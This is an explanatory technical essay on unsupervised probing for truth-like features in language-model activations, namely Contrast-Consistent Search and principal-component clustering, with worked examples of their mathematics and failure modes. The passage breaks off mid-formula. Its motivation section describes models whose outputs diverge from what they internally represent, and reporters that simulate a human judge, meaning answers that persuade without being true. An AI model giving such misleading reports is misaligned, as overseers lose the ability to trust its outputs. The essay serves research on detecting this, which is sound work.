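# Finding truth-like features in language-model activations by principal components and bimodal clustering

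## What are these methods looking for?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and in many models these numbers differ in a regular way between true and false sentences. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether this difference can be found without labelling any sentence as true or false. Its best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a small classifier to obey a rule of logic. A cruder method, Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC), sorts the lists of numbers into two groups, in the hope that these correspond to "true" and "false". One version of CRC splits the data along the direction in which they vary most, the top principal component (TPC). The other, Bimodal Salience Search (BSS), looks for the direction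 along which the data separate most cleanly into two clusters.

### Activations, directions and probes

Today's language models split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which typically has thousands of entries. Burns and colleagues mostly use the last layer's activation at the last token of the text.

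The individual entries of an activation usually mean little, but researchers have had more success interpreting directions. A direction θ is a vector with as many entries as the activation φ(x) of a text x. The projection of the text onto θ is the number θᵀφ(x), found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If the projection is high for cheerful texts and low for gloomy ones, θ represents sentiment. Burns (2022), in *How Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a companion post to the paper, cites word vectors as precedent: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". He expects truth to have a similarly simple form. This is a guess about how networks are organised. Many directions will represent nothing of interest, so Kaarel Hänni, who wrote a theoretical follow-up for a team of researchers,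 calls arbitrary directions "prefeatures".

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations without changing the network. The standard kind projects the activations onto a direction, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability. Supervised training requires a few hundred texts labeled with the right answers. CCS and CRC don't need these labels, but they still depend on a direction that a supervised probe could have found. Burns and colleagues list this among their limitations, saying that the model must be able to judge whether a text is true and must do so while processing it. They add that nobody knows exactly when those conditions hold.

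### Why search without labels?

A supervised probe learns to predict the labels it is given. This works for questions people can answer, but where people don't know the answer or are mistaken about it, the labels are missing or wrong.

Asking the model directly does not solve the problem. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that people often write false things, so the likeliest continuation of a text is not always the truthful one. Training on human approval rewards answers that the evaluator finds convincing, even if they are false. The general difficulty is called "eliciting latent knowledge", and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates its classic form as a choice between two kinds of reporter: a "direct translator", which reports what the network internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited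 evidence. The two give the same answers wherever the judge has enough evidence to reach the right conclusion, so checking answers in those cases cannot tell them apart.

Burns and colleagues tried to make models' outputs diverge from their internal representations by starting prompts with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models. UnifiedQA gave worse answers while the accuracy of the CCS probe on its activations held steady, as one would hope. But a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the strangeness of the prompt, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. The test is therefore weak evidence that UnifiedQA's activations encoded the right answers when its outputs were wrong.

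Burns also gives a methodological argument for avoiding labels. He reasons that an unsupervised method treats questions humans can answer the same way as questions they can't, so its success on the first kind is some evidence about its performance on the second. A commenter on his post objected that clustering and similar methods work only if truth has a simple representation, in which case a well-regularised supervised probe should work too, and extra labels could only help. Burns largely conceded that going without labels is mostly useful for validation. That seems right, because a method that recovers the answers without being given them has passed a harder test than one trained on them. More recently, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-wrote, reports a label-free algorithm that competes with training on human labels for common misconceptions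 and for checking mathematics.

### One film review, two texts

The methods use contrast pairs instead of labels. For example, suppose the question is whether the sentiment of the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. The contrast pair is the question followed by the answer "positive" and the same question followed by the answer "negative". The two texts differ only in the last word, and exactly one of them is true, but no one has to label which one.

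The two texts in a Yes/No pair should produce different activations because they end in different words and because one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest. But as Hänni points out, "ends with Yes" flips within every pair just as reliably as truth does, so a search for something that flips could find that feature instead and still appear to succeed.

Burns and colleagues deal with this by normalising each group of texts separately. They compute the mean activation μ⁺ of all the texts with one answer and the mean μ⁻ of all the texts with the other, and subtract each mean from its own group. (They also divide each group by a number that reflects its average size, which they describe as less essential.) The contrast difference for question i is then

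cᵢ = (φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺) − (φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻).

Here is an invented example with four reviews and activations of only two entries. The method never sees the second column.

| Review | Verdict | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Contrast difference cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | favourable | (14, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| B | favourable | (13, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| C | unfavourable | (10, 3) | (3, 4) | (−3, −1) |
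| D | unfavourable | (11, 2) | (2, 5) | (−1, −3) |
| Mean | | (12, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |

Clustering the eight raw activations would separate the texts by answer word, because the first entry is at least 10 in every "positive" text and at most 3 in every "negative" one. Subtracting each group's mean removes that gap. Review A's activations become (2, 0) and (−1, −1), and their difference is (3, 1). Taking the difference also removes anything that adds the same amount to both texts of a pair, such as the topic of the review. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) relies on the same cancellation with pairs of plain sentences that differ in one content word.

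The subtraction removes only the part of the answer word's effect that is constant across questions. If the word "positive" shifts the activation one way after a horror film and another way after a comedy, some of that effect remains. A reviewer in the comments on Burns's post cites later experiments suggesting that information about the label does sometimes remain. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) normalises within clusters of similar pairs to suppress other features that might mislead the search.

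The mean can also contain some of the truth signal. Suppose nine in ten reviews are favourable, and truth alone would put favourable reviews at +1 and unfavourable ones at −1. Centring moves them to +0.2 and −1.8, so zero, the natural place to split them, is now close to the larger group. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their datasets, but balancing requires labels.

The two texts in a pair may also differ in a way nobody intended. If one text negates the other, the word "not" has its own direction, so *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* keeps both sentences affirmative. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a less obvious case in a dataset about causes and effects, where the two candidate answers often differ in pleasantness as well as correctness.

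### Variance, covariance and principal components

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. In the table, the first entries of the contrast differences are 3, 1, −3 and −1, with mean zero, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. The second entries also have variance 5. Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is the average, over all cases, of the product of their deviations from the mean. Here it is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3, so a review that scores high on one entry tends to score high on the other.

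Because the entries move together, the data spread out more along a diagonal than along either axis. For a direction θ = (θ₁, θ₂) of length one, the variance of the projections is

θ₁² × 5 + θ₂² × 5 + 2θ₁θ₂ × 3.

The variance is 8 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and 2 along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2. No direction has a variance greater than 8, so (1, 1)/√2 is the top principal component, the direction of length one with the greatest variance. The next principal component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first. In two dimensions, the only such direction is (1, −1)/√2.

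When we project the reviews onto the top component, A and B both land at about 2.8, and C and D at about −2.8. Splitting them at zero recovers the verdicts without using any labels.

Schouten and Bloem use the identity Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B) to explain why truth should dominate the variance. The difference between two quantities varies most when each varies a lot and they move in opposite ways, as truth does within a contrast pair. In the example, the projections of the two texts onto (1, 1)/√2 have variance 2 each and covariance −2, so their difference has variance 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. On the other diagonal they have variance 1 each and covariance 0, so their difference has variance 2. But a direction unrelated to truth can also have the most variance, either because it varies enormously in both texts, even if they don't move in opposite ways, or because it flips within pairs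 as truth does.

CCS uses the flip directly. Its probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for one text of the pair and p⁻ for the other, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared bracket is small when the two probabilities sum to one, and the last term penalises the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. According to Burns, the clustering methods came first, and he developed CCS while trying to explain what they were doing.

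### Which cluster is "true"?

Clustering, principal component analysis and CCS each return two groups without identifying which is true and which is false. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" doesn't change the clusters. A principal component has no preferred sign: (−1, −1)/√2 gives the same variance as (1, 1)/√2. Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ throughout leaves the CCS loss unchanged.

Burns and colleagues decide which group to call true by scoring both possibilities on the test set and reporting the better score. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means the score can never fall below 50%, and a method that got every question wrong would score 100%. Guessing by coin toss on 400 balanced test questions would average about 52%. The reviewer on Burns's post complains that this undercuts the claim to use no labels and gives CCS a small advantage over methods that have to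 commit to an answer. Relying on reports from collaborators, the reviewer thinks a fairer comparison would noticeably lower the headline numbers without overturning the results.

The paper's appendix proposes a way to identify the true and false clusters without labels, at least in principle. If "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" fall into different clusters, one is true and the other false, though the clustering doesn't show which. Either way, joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Where these joined sentences fall therefore shows which cluster is which.

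The authors did not carry this out. It needs a model that evaluates compound sentences and a direction that treats them like simple ones. The format is a further obstacle, because questions with answers attached are harder to join than plain propositions, as Hänni, Laurito and colleagues note in *RFC Possible Ways to Expand on Discovering Latent Knowledge*. The nearest evidence comes from *CCS on Compound Sentences*, a forum post that tested CCS probes on pairs of answers joined by "and" or "or". With Llama 3 70B, probes trained on simple answers reached about 75% on "and" sentences but only 61% on "or" sentences, where random probes got 55%. Supervised probes reached 97% on both, so the activations did contain the information. The post suggests that CCS may do worse on "or" sentences because "or" is ambiguous and can mean "one or both" or "just one".

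The post did not try to name clusters this way, but its figures suggest that joining sentences with "and" could work. The only question is which cluster is which, so a majority vote over a few hundred joined sentences could tolerate many individual mistakes, as long as they are not all biased in the same direction. In practice, labeling a few undisputed sentences would be easier. The method would then no longer be entirely unsupervised, but it would lose little else.

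### "Truth-like" features

A direction that sorts the test questions correctly may not represent what the model believes, even when the clusters are correctly named. Burns calls such features "truth-like" and guesses that models of the time represented something close to "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond that. He says the paper does not show how to separate that feature from a model's own beliefs, or that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense. Test questions with answers that people agree on cannot show which of the two a direction represents, because both would sort those questions the same way.

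He had a plan for future models. If a model represents only a few truth-like features, researchers could list them all and test each one on questions too hard for any human. A feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50/50 on these questions, while a feature for the model's own belief should give confident answers.

A commenter on the post doubted that there are "only a few" truth-like features. Suppose a network stores each of three facts in its own entry of the activation, as +1 when a text asserts the fact and −1 when it denies it. The direction (1, 1, 1) then gives the correct sign for all three. But (1, −1, 1), which gets the middle fact backwards, also gives opposite numbers to every statement and its denial, and so does every other combination of signs. That makes 8 consistent directions for three facts, and 2ᵈ for d facts. Another commenter answered that a network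 cannot compute more distinct features than its parameters allow. That is true, but a search over directions can return any direction that passes the test, whether or not the network uses it. The first commenter thought a real network was unlikely to store facts this neatly, and expected them to come in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and the other rejects. Each group could still be flipped separately, and a statement and its negation would still get opposite values.

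## How does the top-principal-component method work?

The top-principal-component method (TPC) finds the direction along which the contrast differences vary most and treats it as the direction of truth. Burns and colleagues carry it out in six steps.

1. Run the model on both texts of each contrast pair and keep the activation at the last token. Some models, such as T5, have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. If the activations come from the encoder, the candidate answer must be part of what the encoder reads, or both texts of a pair would give the same activation.
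2. Normalise the two groups of activations as before. If the dataset words its questions in several ways, do this separately for each wording.
3. Compute the contrast difference cᵢ for each pair.
4. Compute the top principal component θ of the contrast differences.
5. Project each contrast difference onto it, giving one number θᵀcᵢ per question.
6. Put the questions with negative numbers in one cluster and those with positive numbers in the other.

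Step 4 uses the covariance matrix C, which has the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For the four film reviews above, its rows are (5, 3) and (3, 5). A principal component is a vector θ that C stretches without turning, so Cθ = λθ, where λ is the variance along θ. Multiplying C by (1, 1)/√2 gives 8 times the same vector, and 8 is the variance found earlier. Standard software solves this equation directly, so TPC gives the same clusters on every run. CCS starts from a random direction and can reach different solutions on different runs, so Burns and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

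Step 2 divides everything in a group by the same average size, so the relative variances of different directions don't change. A direction with a hundred times the variance of another before the division still has a hundred times the variance after it.

### Ten pairs of gendered words

Burns and colleagues describe TPC as similar in spirit to a method from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). That paper is about word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Its vectors have 300 entries and were learned from Google News. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to find the direction that represents gender so that they could remove stereotypes from words like "nurse".

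"She" minus "he" is a rough estimate of the gender direction, but any single pair is unreliable. "Man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. The paper therefore uses ten pairs, including "daughter"/"son" and "Mary"/"John", scales each difference to length one and computes the principal components. One component accounts for most of the variance. Ten random vectors would also give somewhat unequal components, so the paper repeats the calculation 1,000 times with random vectors. In those runs, the variance declines much more gradually from one component to the next. Ten pairs is a small sample, but random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so chance is a poor explanation for such a dominant component.

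The principal component can be computed without knowing which text in each contrast pair is true. A pair's difference enters the covariance matrix only through products of its own entries, and these products stay the same when the whole difference changes sign. For example, (−3) × (−1) equals 3 × 1. A pair therefore makes the same contribution whether the true or the false text comes first. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew which word in each of their pairs was the female one, but the principal component did not need this information either, because "he" minus "she" contributes the same as "she" minus "he".

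The order within each pair matters for centring. If the female word always comes first, subtracting the female mean from the female words and the male mean from the male words removes most of the gender difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid this by centring each pair on its own midpoint. TPC must subtract the group means to remove the effect of the answer word, and this preserves the difference between true and false texts only if the true text comes first in some pairs and second in others. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", the subtraction would remove that difference along with the effect of the word "Yes".

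### Why might variance point to truth?

The paper motivates TPC with the claim that a direction that separates two clusters well should have high variance. TPC relies on the converse, that a high-variance direction separates the clusters, which doesn't follow from that claim. The converse is plausible here because the pairs are constructed so that truth is the main difference between the two texts.

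The earlier identity for the variance of a difference makes this more precise, in a form due to the researcher Nora Belrose. Let X and Y be the projections of the two normalised texts onto some direction. Both have mean zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E is the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two texts of a pair get scores of opposite sign, which corresponds to consistency. CCS trains its probe for the same two properties. The connection is easier to see from the identity (X − Y)² = 2X² + 2Y² − (X + Y)². If the scores were rescaled probabilities, X = 2p⁺ − 1 and Y = 2p⁻ − 1, then (X + Y)² would be exactly four times the consistency penalty in the CCS loss.

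But under TPC, large scores can make up for poor consistency. Suppose one direction gives every text a score of +1 or −1, and the scores within a pair are unrelated. Its variance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Another direction gives scores of +0.5 and −0.5, always with opposite signs within a pair, and has variance 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. TPC ranks the first direction higher, although it gives both texts the same score on half the questions. If these scores are converted to probabilities as above, the CCS loss is 0.75 for the first direction and about 0.06 for the second, so the second is much better under CCS. Large scores also count for more under TPC because projections, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

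### Two clusters and some noise

A simple model shows when TPC succeeds. Suppose that each contrast difference is

cᵢ = yᵢm + noise,

where yᵢ is +1 if the first text of the pair is true and −1 if the second is, and m is a fixed vector that represents the effect of truth. The labels yᵢ are balanced, half +1 and half −1. The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix S, and is unrelated to the labels. It stands for everything else that varies from question to question, including whatever remains of the answer word's effect. Davis, Díaz and Wang (2021), in *Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance*, study this model with normally distributed noise.

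The covariance matrix of the contrast differences is then mmᵀ + S, and the variance along a direction θ of length one is

(θᵀm)² + θᵀSθ.

The first term is the variance due to truth and the second is the variance due to noise. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the second term is always σ², so the total is largest when θ points along m, which maximizes the first term. The top component is therefore exactly the direction of truth, however strong the noise, given enough data to estimate it. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) cites a more general result by Vempala and Wang that, for k groups with equal noise in all directions, the span of the top k components contains the mean of every group.

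The method can misclassify questions even when it finds the right direction. If m has length σ, the two clusters overlap heavily, and the best direction classifies only 84% of questions correctly.

The noise doesn't have to be equal in all directions. The variance along the top component is at least the variance along m, which is at least |m|². So if s is the largest noise variance in any direction, the squared cosine of the angle between the top component and m is at least 1 − s/|m|². If truth contributes ten times as much variance as the noise does in its noisiest direction, the top component is within about 18 degrees of m. When s reaches |m|², the bound falls to zero and no longer limits the angle.

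### When a noisier direction wins

Davis and colleagues give an example in which truth contributes as much variance as the largest noise direction. The effect of truth is m = (0, 1), and the noise has variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The cluster centres are 2 apart along the second axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the clusters are very well separated. But the total variance is 1 along the first axis and 1.01 along the second, so truth has only a 1% lead. If the noise variance along the first axis rises from 1 to 1.02, the top component switches to that axis, which contains no information about truth, and TPC's accuracy falls from almost 100% to 50%, even though the clusters are as well separated as before. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* calls this shape "parallel pancakes", meaning two flat clouds that lie close together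 and are wide in every direction except the one that separates them.

The method can also fail partially. Let m = (1, 1), with noise variance 1.6 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The table compares three directions, assuming normally distributed noise and a split at zero.

| Direction | Variance from truth | Variance from noise | Total variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the top component | 1.80 | 1.30 | 3.10 | 88% |
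| (1, 1), the direction of m | 2.00 | 0.85 | 2.85 | 94% |
| (1, 16), the best classifier | 1.12 | 0.11 | 1.23 | 99.9% |

The noise pulls the top component away from m and towards the first axis. The best direction for a classifier is S⁻¹m, which divides the effect of truth along each axis by the noise there, and so gives more weight than m does to the axis with little noise. This is the standard linear discriminant. Computing it requires m and S, which TPC does not estimate separately.

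Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, made the general point long before anyone applied these methods to language models. Statisticians used to reduce their data to the components with the most variance before looking for clusters. Chang proved, for a mixture of two normal distributions, that this is not justified in general. In the notation used here, the separation between the clusters along a principal component θₖ with variance λₖ increases with

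(θₖᵀm)²/λₖ,

the fraction of that component's variance that comes from truth. TPC chooses the component with the largest λₖ, whatever this fraction is. In the modified example from Davis and colleagues, the fraction is zero for the top component and 99% for the other.

Chang also generated data in which the information lies in the components with the largest and smallest variance. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (Scrucca, 2015) reproduced this example with 300 points, 15 variables and two groups containing roughly 20% and 80% of the points. A plot of the first two components showed no clusters, and separating the groups required both the first and fifteenth components. The table above is a smaller example of this, since its best direction combines the top component with the one that TPC discards.

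This happens with real data too. Davis and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of T-shirts and tops and 1,000 of pullovers, and projected them onto the top two components. They then ran k-means, a common algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and so tends to divide data across their widest spread. K-means put 44.8% of the pictures in the wrong group, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own algorithm, designed for unequal noise, got 7.1% wrong on the same two-dimensional data. The top two components therefore contained the distinction, but it did not lie along the direction of greatest spread.

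Scaling the variables can determine whether TPC works, even though it leaves the groups intact. In *Tandem clustering with invariant coordinate selection*, Alfons, Archimbaud and colleagues (2022) generated 850 points around one centre and 150 around another, ten standard deviations apart on the first of two variables. They then scaled both variables to have variance one, so neither stood out. The top component therefore depended on a chance correlation between the variables, and it missed the groups. On the original scale, the first variable has a variance of about 13.75 and the second has a variance of 1, so TPC would have found the right direction easily.

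### Splitting at zero

TPC's last step divides the projections at zero. Subtracting the group means gives the contrast differences a mean of zero, so this splits the questions at their average projection. With balanced labels, that average lies midway between the cluster centres, which is the best place to split two clusters of equal width.

Unbalanced labels move the average towards the larger cluster, as they did when nine in ten reviews were favourable. If a fraction p of the questions has yᵢ = +1, centring puts the two clusters at 2(1 − p) and −2p times m. How much accuracy falls depends on the noise. If m has length 1 and the noise along it has a standard deviation of 0.5, the split at zero classifies 98% of the questions correctly when p is 0.5, 92% when p is 0.7, and 69% when p is 0.9. In the last case, giving every question the same answer would score 90%. Nearly all the errors come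 from the larger cluster, a third of which falls on the wrong side of zero. Moving the split to −0.8, midway between the centres, would bring the accuracy back to 98% or a little more.

Imbalance also makes the direction itself harder to find. The variance due to truth shrinks from |m|² to 4p(1 − p)|m|², which is 36% of its value with balanced labels when p is 0.9. A noise direction that had less variance than the truth direction with balanced labels may now have more and become the top principal component. Moving the threshold does not correct this.

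Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets, so their results are weak evidence of how much accuracy this loses in practice. Someone with unlabelled questions could choose the threshold from the projections, for example by fitting two normal curves to them and splitting where the curves cross. CCS learns a constant along with its direction, so it can shift its dividing line. This may explain part of the small gap between the two methods, because TPC could find an equally good direction and still lose accuracy by splitting the projections in the wrong place. A fairer comparison would use a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the probability that a random question from one class scores higher than a random question from the other.

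The fixed threshold also makes each answer depend on the other questions in the dataset. When Burns and colleagues applied a direction found on one dataset to another, they normalised the new dataset separately, which moved zero to the new average. A single new question has no such average, so it must be normalised with the means of an earlier dataset. If its activations differ from that dataset's for an unrelated reason, such as a change of topic that affects the two answers differently, the question can fall on the wrong side of zero even though the direction is right.

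## Why does variance depend on how activations are scaled?

Burns and colleagues raise a further objection to TPC in their appendix. A network can represent a feature with large numbers that later layers multiply by small weights, or with small numbers that later layers multiply by large weights, and produce the same outputs either way. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different variance along the feature's direction. Because TPC ranks directions by variance, it can give different answers for the two networks.

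### Same outputs, different variances

Suppose a layer's activation h affects the rest of the network only through the product Wh, where W is a matrix of weights. Take any invertible matrix A, replace h by Ah, and replace W by WA⁻¹. The next step then computes

WA⁻¹Ah = Wh,

exactly as before, so the model still gives every word the same probability. But each contrast difference cᵢ has become Acᵢ, and the covariance matrix C has become ACAᵀ.

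In an invented example, activations have two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1, depending on which text of the pair is true. The second is a nuisance, +2 or −2, unrelated to truth. The rest of the network uses only a weighted sum of the two, with weight 6 on the first and 1 on the second. Suppose we triple the first coordinate and cut its weight from 6 to 2.

| Contrast difference | Effect with weights (6, 1) | Contrast difference after tripling | Effect with weights (2, 1) |
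|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 8 | (3, 2) | 8 |
| (1, −2) | 4 | (3, −2) | 4 |
| (−1, 2) | −4 | (−3, 2) | −4 |
| (−1, −2) | −8 | (−3, −2) | −8 |
| Variances: 1 and 4 | | Variances: 9 and 4 | |

Rescaling the network changes the feature TPC finds from the nuisance to truth and raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%. The effects on the rest of the network are the same in every row.

Stretching the activations by a factor k along any direction θ in which the contrast differences vary multiplies the variance along θ by k², and the top component approaches θ as k grows. So if some direction tracks the length of the film review, TPC sorts the questions by length in some equivalent network.

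A supervised probe doesn't have this problem as long as its training doesn't penalise large weights. If the truth coordinate triples, the probe can divide its weight on that coordinate by three and give the same answers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that if rewriting a network's weights changes a quantity but not the function the network computes, the quantity is a property of those particular weights and not of the function. The paper sorts common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Only rotations and uniform scaling preserve the leading principal components, because PCA compares lengths in different directions. Computing the difference between the average activations of two classes doesn't require this comparison, but it does require labels.

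### Where in a transformer is the scale free?

The derivation assumed that the rest of the network uses h only through a matrix product. In transformer language models, this is true only in some places.

Just before the output, the model turns a text x into a final vector λ(x), takes its dot product with a vector γ(y) for each word y to get a score, and converts the scores to probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that multiplying every γ(y) by the same invertible matrix leaves the probabilities unchanged if λ(x) is multiplied by the inverse transpose of that matrix. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so they conclude that it does not single out a natural way to measure lengths and angles.

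Ordinary models already contain parameters that could do some of this rescaling. Before the output, a normalisation step typically multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Tripling one of these factors and dividing the matching output weights by three changes that coordinate's variance but leaves the model's output the same. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar change before compressing a model, moving the learned factors out of the normalisation steps and into the weight matrices that follow.

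How fully the objection applies to the original experiments depends on whether the activations were taken before or after the model's final normalisation. If they were taken after it, later weights can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the activations. Burns and colleagues use the "hidden states" that the Hugging Face library returns, by default from the last layer. Their paper does not specify whether these come before or after the normalisation, which depends on the library's code for each model. Later weights can also cancel such a matrix in T5 and UnifiedQA, where the activations come from the encoder. The decoder uses the encoder's final output only through its attention key and value matrices, which could absorb the change.

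In the middle layers, by contrast, the activation is usually the residual stream, a running total to which each block of the network adds its output. A block normalises this total before using it. The common method RMSNorm divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), which prevents later weights from cancelling most rescalings. For example, RMSNorm turns the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). If we triple the first coordinate before normalising and divide it by three afterwards, we get about (0.30, 0.41), which is 51% of (0.6, 0.8). Starting from (4, 3), the same steps give 40% of the normalised original. Because this factor varies from one text to another, no fixed change to the later weights can correct for it.

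Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so a rotation has the same effect whether it is applied before or after RMSNorm's division by length. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that any rotation of the residual stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged if every matrix that writes to the stream or takes input from it is rotated to match. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses the same theorem, adds that RMSNorm's learned scale factors must first be moved into the neighbouring weights. Scaling the whole stream uniformly also leaves the outputs unchanged, since dividing by the length removes the scaling. *DOTResize* (2025) fits a general invertible matrix around RMSNorm, but only by splitting it into a rotation applied before the normalisation and a remainder applied afterwards.

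Rotations and uniform scaling do not affect TPC. A rotation turns the data and the top component together, so the projections stay the same, and uniform scaling multiplies every variance by the same number. The objection as Burns and colleagues state it therefore does not strictly hold in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm.

When activations are normalised, scaling them up along one direction and scaling later weights down to match leaves the network's behaviour approximately unchanged. Suppose the truth direction accounts for 0.1% of an activation's squared length, which would be a large share for one direction among thousands. Tripling the activation along this direction raises the squared length by 0.8% and the length by about 0.4%. If later weights divide by three along the same direction, the only remaining effect is that each normalised activation shrinks by about 0.4%. Such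 errors could build up over many layers, but the example suggests that a network could have nine times the variance along one direction and behave almost identically.

LayerNorm, an older method that many models still use, subtracts the average of all the coordinates before dividing, so it removes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this direction as the reason LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, is not compatible with every rotation. If every block normalises its input this way, the residual stream could vary enormously along (1, 1, …, 1), and TPC would then choose that direction even though it has no effect on the output.

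The same objection applies in full inside the attention blocks, where the model multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors to decide how much each token should draw on the others. Yao and colleagues note that you can cancel the effect of any invertible matrix applied to the queries by applying its inverse transpose to the keys. A common way of encoding word positions reduces this freedom, they add, but does not remove it. They apply the point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens according to the angles between their keys. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

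Even when the scale is fixed, a direction's effect on the output depends on the weights that act on it as well as the spread of the activations along it. Variance alone therefore does not measure that effect. In the original example, the nuisance has four times the variance of truth but only a third of the effect, ±2 instead of ±6.

### How uneven are the scales in practice?

The objection matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first noticing, in 2021, that a few coordinates of GPT-2's activations are extremely large. Later researchers described a more extreme version, called massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size.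 *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) puts the usual number at fewer than ten.

Massive activations probably do little direct harm to TPC. They occur at a single token position, often the start of the text, while Burns and colleagues use the last token. They also hardly change from one input to another, so subtracting the group means removes most of them and leaves little variance.

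Ordinary outlier coordinates, which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from massive activations, are more likely to cause trouble. Suppose a typical coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and an outlier coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation across texts of 10% of that, or 5. The outlier then has 25 times the variance of the typical coordinate. This affects TPC only if the two texts in a pair differ along the outlier coordinate, but even a small part of the variation could outweigh a truth signal of ordinary size.

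There is evidence both that models need these large values and that the values are accidents of training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* describes massive activations as fixed biases that the network depends on, and reports a claim that they cause "attention sinks", tokens that absorb most of the attention. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether a different architecture would make them unnecessary by giving models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel from which to produce their answers. The models developed the same kind of outlier inside the new channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

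However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work by Ahmadian and colleagues showing that outlier coordinates depend on training conditions. It also cites Park and colleagues (a different group from the one above), who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with another optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. That model did not develop the usual outliers. Both views may be right. A model may need some fixed bias, but the size of that bias and the coordinates that hold it may depend on how the model was trained.

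Size also shouldn't be treated as a sign of meaning because the origin of these values can be explained without reference to what they represent. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activations in each model to a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward layer. When this coordinate passes a certain level, the layer's output becomes massive in a few coordinates.

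Engineers also rescale trained models on purpose, in a way close to the invented example above. Outliers make it hard to store activations at low precision because a few huge values stretch the range the stored numbers must cover. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes SmoothQuant, a compression method that moves this problem from the activations to the weights through an algebraically equivalent rescaling. Before any rounding, the rescaled model computes the same outputs as the original, but its activations have different variances where the rescaling applies.

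### What does each normalisation remove?

Researchers can normalise activations before applying PCA, and the options differ in which rescalings they undo.

| Normalisation | Rescalings it undoes | What PCA still has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for each group of texts | Uniform scaling | All differences in variance between directions |
| Each coordinate's standard deviation | Any separate scaling of the coordinates | Correlations within pairs and between coordinates |
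| Whitening | Any invertible matrix, up to a rotation | Nothing |

Burns and colleagues use a single factor for each group, so the objection still applies. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a critique of label-free methods, subtracts each group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. This most naturally means that each coordinate is divided by its own standard deviation. If so, it is a substantial change to TPC, although the paper presents it as part of the standard set-up.

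After the division, each coordinate has variance 1 in both groups. By the earlier identity for the variance of a difference, its contrast difference has variance

1 + 1 − 2ρ,

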